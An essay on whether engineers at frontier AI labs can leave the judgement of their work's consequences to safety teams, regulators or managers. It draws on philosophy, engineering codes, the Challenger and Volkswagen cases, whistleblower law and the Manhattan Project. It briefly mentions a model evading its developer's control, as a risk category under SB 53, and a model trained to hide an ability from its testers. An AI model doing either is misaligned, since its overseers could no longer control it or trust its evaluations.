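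Douglas argues that scientists could be fully relieved of the duty to consider consequences only if overseers followed each project through every stage and had the authority to change the scientists' choices. Ethics boards that approve experiments on people do much less, because they review a project at one stage. She also argues that scientists can't consider consequences only when they design a study, because studies rarely go as planned and nobody writes a protocol for an event that nobody expects. Scientists must therefore either keep the duty or give up the autonomy that Bridgman wanted to protect. Douglas thinks ethics boards and public discussion can share the work, so scientists need not bear the whole burden alone. She expects most research to continue, some of it with changes.

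The choice is less painful for a commercial engineer than for a university physicist, because the engineer has less autonomy to lose and a company could put a safety researcher on every engineering team. Douglas doubted that anyone could set up adequate oversight for science as a whole, but it would be easier to try in a single lab. Her point about hidden choices is harder to answer, because even a safety researcher on the team can weigh only the choices she hears about.

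Official opinion has since moved toward Douglas's view. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, reports that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities tie the freedom to do research to social responsibility, whereas the prevailing view in the later twentieth century treated the two as opposed. She adds that much of the system for overseeing research still dates from the older view.

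### Four conditions for delegation

Douglas doesn't give a checklist, but one can summarise what her argument requires of delegation in four conditions:

1. Someone has given the delegate the task of judging the consequences in question.
2. The delegate has the facts.
3. The delegate can stop or change the work.
4. The delegate is independent enough to do so when it would cost the organisation something.

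The first comes from her account of the defence lawyer, the second from the choices that outsiders cannot see, and the third from her demand that overseers be able to alter the scientists' decisions. The fourth goes somewhat beyond her text. Overseers protect no one if they are afraid to use their authority, and Thompson explicitly asks for independence when he describes his overseers.

A team that only decides whether to release a model fails the first condition for anything the model does inside the company before release. A team that learns of a new training method from a one-line entry in a change log probably fails the second. The engineer can often fix such gaps without taking over the whole judgement. She can write a page explaining which abilities her method is likely to add, or ask her manager to put someone in charge of watching the model during internal tests. She will find it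 much harder to give the team authority or independence. If the team lacks these, she may have to take her concern to company leadership or the board, or decline the work.

The engineer cannot demand proof that all four conditions hold, or delegation would save her no effort. A pharmacist trusts the doctor's diagnosis but calls to check if the prescription is for ten times the usual dose. The engineer can likewise rely on a safety team until she learns something a competent team would want to know, or sees that the team has stopped doing its job.

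*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* describes how American bank regulators divided responsibility for checking the mathematical models that banks use. Their 2011 guidance set up three lines of defence: the people who build and own a model, an independent group that validates it, and the bank's internal auditors. The regulators also asked for "effective challenge" from objective people who understand the model's limits. Under this arrangement, the builders delegate much of the checking but remain responsible for part of it.

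Even a perfect safety team would need the engineer to pass on the facts that only she knows, and to do that she has to think about which facts might matter. This is an argument for the third answer she could give, that part of the judgement stays with her however good the team is.

### "My share is tiny"

An engineer might say that her own part in a project is too small to matter. Derek Parfit argued against this reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

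He also warned against ignoring small probabilities, using nuclear engineers as an example. Suppose each of a reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If designers ignored every chance that small, there would soon be a catastrophe, because there are many components, reactors and days.

Even a tiny share of the risk from AI can amount to many deaths. If advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected death toll is 10% of 8 billion, or 800 million. An engineer whose work raises that risk by a millionth of its size, from 10% to 10.00001%, adds 800 expected deaths, and lowering it by the same fraction prevents 800.

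The 10% is an assumption. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would get 8 expected deaths, which is still a lot for one person's work. The calculation also leaves out the people whom AI might save by speeding up medicine. The engineer cannot measure a change of one millionth, and she may not even know its direction, since a more efficient training method could help a careful lab stay ahead or help a careless one catch up. So she cannot use the figure of 800 to decide whether to do the work. But it does give her a reason to spend an afternoon explaining her method to the safety team, because even a minute chance of preventing a disaster would make the afternoon worthwhile.

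### "It will happen anyway"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example of the excuse that the work will go ahead anyway. George is a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says the research will continue whatever George does, and if George refuses, the job will probably go to a man without such scruples, who will pursue the work with greater zeal. If only outcomes matter, George should obviously accept, since his family would gain and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that the answer was so obvious. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and that a theory which tells George to put aside his deepest convictions because of other people's plans is an attack on his integrity.

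George knows something about who would replace him, but an engineer at a lab usually doesn't know who would replace her. Her replacement might be less skilled, or might arrive six months later, when the safety team has better tests. If the lab hires every good engineer it can find, she may not be taking anyone else's place, and her arrival would add one more person to the work. A replacement would also have to leave another job, possibly at a rival lab or on a safety team.

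Predictions of this kind can also go out of date. The physicist Leo Szilard and his allies pressed for an American atomic programme in 1939 because they feared a German bomb. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that Hitler decided against an atomic programme in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago. The fear was reasonable in 1939, but anyone whose justification depends on a rival has to keep checking what the rival is doing.

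Suppose someone else would in fact have done the work. Parfit considered two people who shoot a man at the same instant, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither made any difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Thompson's test of causation gives the same result. If "someone else would have done it" were a valid excuse, both shooters could use it, and nobody would be to blame for the man's death.

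The prediction that dangerous AI "will happen anyway" is partly self-fulfilling when AI labs act on it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that AI might be safer if every lab slowed down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors, so each carries on. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on controlling the pace of automated research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The prediction can be true if only one lab holds back, yet false if all of them do. Someone who sincerely gives it as her reason for building dangerous models should therefore want an agreement that would make it false. If she opposes every such agreement, it probably isn't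 her real reason.

### The excuses AI developers give

In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Griffin, Green and Welie compared excuses like these with what developers have told researchers about their work. They drew on Applbaum's analysis of roles and Thompson's analysis of the problem of many hands. According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, they used 12 earlier studies and identified four common excuses.

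Some developers said they could answer only for the uses they intended. Griffin and her colleagues reply that someone who foresees a misuse should at least design against it. Other developers said they did not know how people would use their systems, and the researchers respond that those who select and refine the data are the best placed to anticipate misuse. A third group felt compelled by their employers, though they often had discretion over matters such as a model's parameters and performance thresholds. The last excuse was that harms such as bias or lost jobs are an unavoidable part of progress. The researchers answer that expecting a harm is a reason to prepare for it.

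Their reply about ignorance is the most open to dispute. *Mele's Digital Zygote* sets out the case for calling developers negligent when a neural network does harm, and notes that this case depends on the harm being foreseeable, which the nature of these systems seems to rule out. A particular output or victim is indeed hard to foresee, but general kinds of ability are less so. The engineer in the example cannot know who will misuse the next model, but she may well know that a model that learns more from the same text will get better at programming, and so at finding flaws in programs.

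Griffin also interviewed more than 40 senior developers for her doctorate. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says the "plausible deniability" of having built only a small piece of a system makes it easier for developers to go along. She thinks companies or their chief executives should bear legal responsibility, but that developers should still have to account for their own choices. Many interviewees were aware of the ethical side of their work but felt they lacked the tools or colleagues to handle it. One had to balance fairness against safety and aimed for a compromise without understanding what the trade-off involved.

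She reports that some developers respond to a request they think is unethical by deliberately doing a bad job or claiming that it isn't technically feasible. This may prevent one harm, but a developer who lies about what is feasible also deprives everyone else of facts they need, including any safety team that relies on that developer.

These findings concern AI developers in general, so they don't establish how common the excuses are at frontier labs. Interviews also can't show that an excuse is bad, because that depends on the arguments about it.

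### Working at a lab in order to make it safer

Some people who take the dangers very seriously work at frontier labs because they have weighed the consequences and concluded that joining does more good than staying away. They therefore don't rely on their role to excuse them.

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developents intend. He came to distrust choosing whichever action seems to have the best consequences, because a person's beliefs about the world may be wrong and the people around her may have distorted them. He looked for principles that would limit the damage if he was mistaken. One is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority available for a risky decision. Another is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He thinks anyone in a race should have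 an exit strategy, keep accurate information about rivals, ask how bad it would really be if a rival won, and seriously try the alternatives to racing. He would also refuse power to people whom nobody can hold accountable.

The demand for overwhelming evidence is hard to quantify. Saunders suggested that benefits ten times the harms might be enough. Readers objected that this would stop responsible developers while others went ahead, and he moved towards requiring roughly a 95% chance of doing more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias.

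He also tried to improve the arrangements he worked under. By his account, an early draft of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew posed a "Critical" level of risk. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such a model unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made one. He remained uneasy that the chief executive could overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and eventually resigned. The drafters might have filled the gap without him, but this is an example of staff strengthening arrangements that other builders would rely on.

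In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was taking a job at Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. No private company, he writes, should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He doesn't think better medicine or economic growth currently justifies building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else might build it anyway.

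He joined partly because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can study dangerous models, publish its findings and support regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, though he notes that a fair comparison would include what its staff would do instead. But he doesn't think his decision depends on this. By default, joining a harmful organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing, but a particular job can still counteract the harm. He leaves open whether taking such a job is always permissible when the results are good, and relies on a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows are right to work at labs.

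An intuition about one's own acquaintances is weak support for such a large conclusion. Carlsmith's reasoning also supports the work of the engineer in the running example less than it supports his own. He hopes to counter the danger, while a better training method strengthens what the lab is already doing, so she would need another reason to think that her work does more good than harm.

Carlsmith also considers whether the prisoner's dilemma obliges Anthropic to stop. He thinks it doesn't, because some competitors say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. He supports enforceable limits on all developers. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

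In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues against taking even safety jobs at these labs. He thinks safety researchers cannot keep up with the complexity other engineers are adding, and that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also make the models easier to sell. Research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers under competitive pressure can move a safety researcher to other work, and she must comply or lose her job. He also thinks her presence helps the lab recruit idealistic people and reassure politicians.

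A representative of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours told Ellen that working at a lab can be the best step for some people, even in a role unrelated to safety. Another commenter made the replaceability argument that someone less concerned about safety would take the job and shift the lab's shared beliefs in that direction. Ellen replied that looking at one person's decision at a time is misleading. He said that if career advisers and the wider safety community stopped endorsing these jobs, they could make it clear to everyone that the work needs restricting. His reply resembles Parfit's point about sets of acts, but it works only if enough people withdraw together.

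The same commenter pointed out that safety staff may not know about everything a lab is developing, and that managers find it easier to dismiss a worried safety researcher than a worried engineer. If so, the engineer who builds the training method may be better informed and more persuasive than the safety team she leaves the judgement to. But the pressures Ellen listed also apply to the engineer, and nobody in the exchange had measured how often engineers who join with good intentions change what a lab does.

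Working inside a lab also gives people a financial interest in what they are judging. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith, who helps to evaluate Claude's character, would accept shares that could lose a fortune in value if he found further training unsafe. Carlsmith had said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, and acknowledged that some distortion might remain. That arrangement would protect him from hardship, but he would still be richer if he found the model safe. The same is true of any safety team whose members own part of the company, however sincere they are.

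## What engineering ethics, codes and law ask of the individual

Engineers were arguing about who should judge the consequences of their work long before frontier labs existed. Samuel Florman, an American civil engineer and writer, made the best-known case for leaving most of that judgement to others, in books such as *Blaming Technology* (1981). He thought engineers owe the public competent and conscientious work, and the public should choose its own goals through elections, laws and regulations. Engineers disagree about nuclear power and weapons as much as anyone else, so if they all let their private morals decide what they built, Florman argued, the outcome would depend on who happened to have the job. He also believed error and sloppiness cause most engineering disasters, and bad intentions cause few, so an engineer who wants to protect people might do more good by checking her calculations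 than by asking whether her work is moral.

Florman delegates to government what the engineer in the running example would delegate to a safety team, so the same four conditions apply. Government comes close to meeting them for a bridge, because inspectors know what to look for and can stop the work. It is much further from meeting them for a new training method. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, use the file-sharing service Napster to show how slowly law can catch up. When Napster started in 1999, its legality was unclear. By the time the courts had decided, other services were using slightly different technology. The Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005, six years after Napster started, and a frontier lab can train several generations of models in that time.

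Stephen Unger, an engineer at Columbia University and author of *Controlling Technology* (1982), thought the profession itself had to protect the public. In a standard example, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in 1972 fired three engineers who had taken their doubts about its automatic train control to a board member. That October, a train ran off the end of the track at Fremont. When the engineers sued, IEEE, the main society for electrical engineers, argued in a brief that an engineer's contract includes an implied duty to protect public safety. The engineers settled before the court ruled on this. Unger wanted engineering societies to support their members in this way routinely.

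In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1998), the philosopher Michael Davis explained why a professional code might bind an engineer who would rather just do her job. He regards the code as an agreement among engineers. A manager can replace one engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe design, but gains nothing by firing her if every other engineer would refuse too. Each engineer benefits when the others keep the agreement, so breaking it would be unfair to them. Fair play among insiders was a poor excuse for harming outsiders, but here it supports a duty to protect outsiders. Davis's argument also weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, but only to the extent that other engineers keep the agreement.

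In *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, Whitbeck follows the philosopher John Ladd in separating official responsibility, which belongs to a job, from professional responsibility. A company can transfer an official responsibility completely from one person to another, so a lab can assign release decisions to someone else. But whatever her job description, an engineer "still has a professional responsibility to draw attention to safety problems", so on this view, too, part of the judgement stays with her.

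Some people ask much more of engineers. *Designing the Future* (Kaplan-Leiserson, 2015) quotes the biomedical engineer Sujata Bhatia and the philosopher John Kaag, who think engineers share the blame for harmful uses of their machines if they failed to weigh the long-term effects. The philosopher Carl Mitcham calls engineers the world's "unacknowledged legislators" and asks whether anyone would let legislators pass laws without thinking about them. His comparison also supports Florman's position, since voters can remove a legislator but not an engineer.

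How much engineers can foresee also matters. Whitbeck describes how accidents have led the public to expect more of them. Car designers must now plan for collisions, though nobody intends a car to collide, and makers of clothes dryers have to consider children who climb inside. She also describes a heart patient who died because a janitor plugged in a faulty vacuum cleaner in the next room, which sent current through the patient's monitoring equipment. Few designers would have foreseen that. By the same reasoning, an AI builder has little excuse for overlooking a kind of misuse that people have already tried with an earlier model, but more excuse for missing an entirely new kind.

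Others would rather examine how decisions are made than how each engineer behaves. Brumsen and Roeser (2004), in *Research in Ethics and Engineering*, discuss Richard Devon's proposal to study whether the right people take part in decisions and understand what a technology may do. They agree that this is worth studying but doubt that good procedures can guarantee good results. They also report Heinz Luegenbiehl's observation that in Japan the company, more than the profession, is responsible for the public's well-being, and that its head may resign over an employee's mistake. The American emphasis on the individual engineer is therefore only one way of organising responsibility.

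### What the codes require, and of whom

The codes of three US-based societies bear most closely on AI builders. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement "under circumstances that endanger life or property", she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. IEEE's code, as revised in 2020, has the same "hold paramount" wording and also requires members to promptly disclose factors that "might endanger the public or the environment", though it does not specify to whom. Because of the word "might", this duty begins earlier than NSPE's duty to notify, which applies only after someone has overruled the engineer.

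The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists, deals most fully with foreseeable harm. Its 2018 code warns that well-intended actions, "including those that accomplish assigned duties", may do harm, and requires members to consider in advance how their decisions could affect people. Members must report signs of risk in a system and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, though the code warns that misguided reports can also do harm. The code calls for extraordinary care with machine learning, and if a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, members must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it.

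Read literally, that last rule would be hard for frontier labs to meet, because they often discover what a model can do only after training it. They could reply that they do reassess their models. But an engineer who changes a training method without asking what abilities it adds has not done what the ACM expects of her, even if she has done what her manager asked.

These codes bind only people who join the societies, and the most a society can do to an offender is expel her. An AI researcher who was expelled would probably keep her job. State licensing boards have more power, because they can take away an engineer's right to practise, and many have adopted rules like NSPE's. But few AI builders need a licence. American states license engineers mainly so that someone qualified is responsible for the plans of buildings, bridges and public works, and most exempt at least some engineers who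 work on their own employer's products. A national body began offering a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The ACM had opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it believed licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable.

Many AI builders would not call themselves engineers. Some trained as mathematicians or physicists, and several labs give most of their technical employees the title "member of technical staff". Whitbeck notes that American physicists had no code of ethics until 1992, and that the first one covered only research ethics, apparently because they saw physics as a discipline, not a profession. Davis's agreement does little to bind people who never saw themselves as party to it, though their general duties still apply.

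### Challenger and the management hat

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended postponing the next morning's launch of Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal. Hot gas had leaked past a seal during the coldest previous launch, when the O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for the morning was far colder. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned his managers in a memo six months earlier that people could die if the seals failed.

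NASA officials on the conference call objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for delay, but the senior manager present, Jerald Mason, said a management decision was needed. He told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had opposed the launch, now supported it. Only the four managers took part in the final decision. The next day Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

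Lund was answering a different question once he began to think as a manager, although the temperature, the O-rings and the evidence had not changed. A manager may weigh a safety worry against a schedule and an important customer, whereas the codes require an engineer to put safety first. Davis points out that the company needed Lund's judgement because he was an engineer, so asking him to set engineering aside removed the reason for consulting him. Lund later told the presidential commission on the accident that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that a launch was safe, but that night felt it had to prove the launch was unsafe.

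Thiokol's engineers had delegated the decision to people with the power to stop the launch, but the commission found that the NASA officials who gave final approval never learned of the engineers' objections. An AI builder's concerns could likewise be lost when her manager summarises them for the safety team, and she would find out only by asking the team what it had heard.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan challenged the simple version of this story in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers as well as managers had come to accept damage to the O-rings because flight after flight had come back safely. The temperature data were also mixed, since hot gas had leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C) too. On Vaughan's account, nobody at Thiokol knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, thinking like an engineer is less of a safeguard than the codes suggest, because engineers'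 own standards can slip. Challenger is famous because it ended in disaster. Nobody has a comparable record of the times when managers overruled engineers' objections and nothing went wrong, so the case cannot show how often an objecting engineer is right.

### When to go outside the company

Boisjoly argued until the managers stopped listening, then went home. Should he have telephoned someone at NASA? The philosopher Richard De George proposed conditions for such cases in the early 1980s, when he was writing about engineers at Ford and the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. He thought an employee may take a concern to the public if three conditions hold:

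1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

She must go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
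5. She has good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm, and that the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

De George did not think Ford's engineers had been obliged to go public. He wanted to protect engineers from being expected to act heroically, and thought companies should build channels for raising concerns that made such heroism unnecessary.

His conditions can require too much of a person before she is permitted to speak. Boisjoly had one night, which was not enough time to work his way up to the board. The conditions can also require too little, since a company could relieve its engineers of the duty to speak by keeping them away from the test results, which would leave them without documents. The fifth condition can similarly excuse someone who has seen earlier warnings fail, because she can reasonably conclude that hers would fail too.

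Davis also objected that Boisjoly became a famous whistleblower by testifying after the accident, when it was too late to prevent the astronauts' deaths. Davis proposed replacing the duty to prevent harm with a duty to avoid complicity. Under this duty, an employee must speak out when she justifiably and correctly believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it if she stays silent. This fits Boisjoly better, and it also suits an AI builder, who usually worries about what her own work contributes to. But she must then judge whether her company is doing serious wrong, instead of whether she can prove a danger, and colleagues at the same lab may disagree about that.

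A builder who suspects that her training method adds a dangerous ability would rarely meet De George's conditions for going public. She would probably lack convincing evidence of serious harm, and the safety team might well act once she had explained the problem. The second and third conditions are much easier to act on. To meet them, she would tell her manager and then whoever else in the company can deal with the danger. This is a small burden and may be all that the situation requires.

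### "I was told to"

Obeying an employer is a poor defence for anyone who knowingly takes part in a crime. Under Principle IV of the UN International Law Commission's 1950 Nuremberg Principles, a superior's order does not free a person from responsibility under international law "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The principles cover war crimes, crimes against humanity and crimes against peace, so they do not apply to ordinary product development.

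The prosecution of James Liang is closer to an engineer's working life. Liang helped Volkswagen develop software that detected official emissions tests, so that its diesel cars controlled their pollution properly during a test but far less on the road. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiracy to defraud the United States and violate the Clean Air Act. His lawyer said he was a loyal employee who had followed orders and had not masterminded the scheme. In August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, both more than prosecutors had requested.

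Liang knew that his work was meant to deceive regulators. The engineer in the running example deceives nobody and breaks no obvious law, so Liang's case gives her little to fear as long as she reports her results honestly. It would become relevant if a manager asked her to train a model to hide an ability from its testers.

Courts very rarely hold employees responsible for what others later do with a product. A British military court in Hamburg considered a similar question in 1946, when it tried three men from a firm that had supplied Auschwitz with the poison gas Zyklon B. It sentenced the owner and his deputy to death but acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician. The court's legal adviser had said that even if Drosihn knew how the camp was using the gas, he was not guilty unless he could have influenced or prevented the supply.

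In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not the engineers. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In civil cases, the injured person usually sues the company, which has more money and is generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. California also requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer by obeying instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employees believed them unlawful at the time. New AI legislation follows the same pattern. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, relies on "frontier developers",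 meaning companies, to take due care over foreseeable risks. It sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest of them, and none for individual engineers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

There are good reasons for this, since a company can buy insurance, change its procedures and pay the victims, and engineers who feared ruin might hide their mistakes.

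### Whistleblower protection in December 2026

The law does more for individuals by protecting some who speak up. Each regime covers different people and different kinds of report:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower statute | All employees | Suspected violations of law |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI rules |
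| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Suspected violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law in the areas covered |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related violations of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

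SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover everyone at a lab. An engineer who improves training methods is not obviously "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk", and a court would have to decide whether occasional safety work was enough to qualify her. Amendments in 2025 removed contractors from the protections, according to an official analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

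The danger also has to be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Bullock and Arnold, writing before SB 53 became law, imagined a lab that releases a model after its own tests show it could carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. SB 53 might not protect even the lab's safety staff if they reported that danger, unless the attacks also threatened many lives.

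Staff who do qualify can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

New York's statute protects the ordinary engineer much better, because it covers reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, as De George would also want. In the EU she needs to point to a breach of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach.

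No federal law is specific to AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would give whistleblowers who suffered retaliation their jobs back and double their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. BillTrack50 records no action on the bill after its referral to a committee the day it was introduced. Two senators offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that this House draft from the same month also has whistleblower provisions but would override some state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues report that the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

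Supporters of the Senate bill still want it to go further. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that the bill extends to former employees and contractors but no further. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, think it is unclear whether the bill would stop a company from taking back an employee's shares, which was the threat in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Bullock and Arnold add that the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative harms or disclosures to journalists. They see a reason for such limits, since a broader law could let a disgruntled employee give trade secrets to a competitor.

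Suppose the engineer works in San Francisco and learns that her method has made a model much better at breaking into computers. Her manager tells her not to bother the safety team with it. If she tells the attorney general that the model is dangerous, SB 53 probably gives her no protection. She has a better case under the general statute if she reports that the company has made a materially false public statement about catastrophic risk or, if it is a large lab, that it has broken its own published safety framework, because SB 53 makes both unlawful. She can therefore report a broken promise more safely than a danger the company never promised to address. A colleague doing the same job in New York could report either.

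She could instead take the facts to someone on the safety team, who can then go to the attorney general with SB 53's protection. That would often be sensible anyway, but she would be relying on that person to act. California's legislators followed the labs' division of labour by protecting the people assigned to judge risk. If Heather Douglas is right that the people doing the work make choices no outsider sees, some of the most useful warnings will come from people SB 53 does not protect.

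She should still tell the safety team what she knows despite the gap, because an ordinary conversation with colleagues seldom puts a job at risk. The gap does make going to the government riskier for her, and De George would let her weigh that risk before deciding that she must.

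## Atomic scientists and the decision to use the bomb

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had no professional code, and no law protected them if they spoke out. They worked on the Manhattan Project, a secret American programme that General Leslie Groves ran for the Army from 1942. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago developed nuclear reactors, and factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, made the explosive material. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed and assembled the bombs.

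Many of the scientists had joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 Germany was losing the war, and its defeat would leave Japan as the only likely target. The scientists had to decide whether to keep working, and whether they should have any say in how the government used the bomb. People who knew much the same facts gave very different answers, and many of their letters and memos survive.

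### Leaving and staying

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with a British team early in 1944. The blog post *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes his explanation that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Germany would not dare to use one. He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany.

Two events took away Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb. He recalls in his 1985 memoir, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints as *Rotblat Account*, that in March 1944 he heard Groves say at dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Late that year he concluded that the Germans had abandoned their own project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

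The head of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted most of them by checking the dates, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. He had to promise to tell nobody why he was leaving, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore never heard his argument and could not consider whether it applied to them.

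Holdren's obituary in *Science*, *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Rotblat was more modest, writing that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

He also described why others stayed. Some wanted to see whether the calculations were right and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples and were "quite content to leave it to others" to decide how to use their work. These are his impressions from forty years later, and he had been forbidden to discuss the subject with colleagues after announcing his departure. He may also have known more about Germany than some of them did, since a group of Chicago scientists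 wrote in June 1945 that they had feared a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe.

Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos, had been a pacifist before the war. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" ("gadget" meant the bomb). In *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982), he recalls that Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with Army intelligence. Wilson held it anyway, in a cold building that housed the cyclotron, his group's particle accelerator. About twenty people came to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the Allies had practically won the war in Europe.

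Oppenheimer came too, and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates from many countries would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and that if they didn't know about the bomb, their plans for peace would already be out of date. Wilson and his friends also suspected that the Army would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed to keep building it so that the world would know it existed.

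This was a serious argument, but events soon made it obsolete. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first bomb test, and most of them did not know the weapon existed. The scientists had also agreed to build a bomb for a demonstration, although nobody in authority had promised that a demonstration would take place. They had lost one reason for the work when Germany collapsed, and had taken a single evening to accept another from the man responsible for getting the work done.

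Wilson later regretted staying. Word and Silence (2019) quotes him as saying that he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and that he cannot understand why he didn't. But leaving "simply was not in the air", and he knew of nobody who had suggested it. He had not heard about Rotblat, who had left the same laboratory a few months earlier under orders to keep his reasons to himself.

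### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

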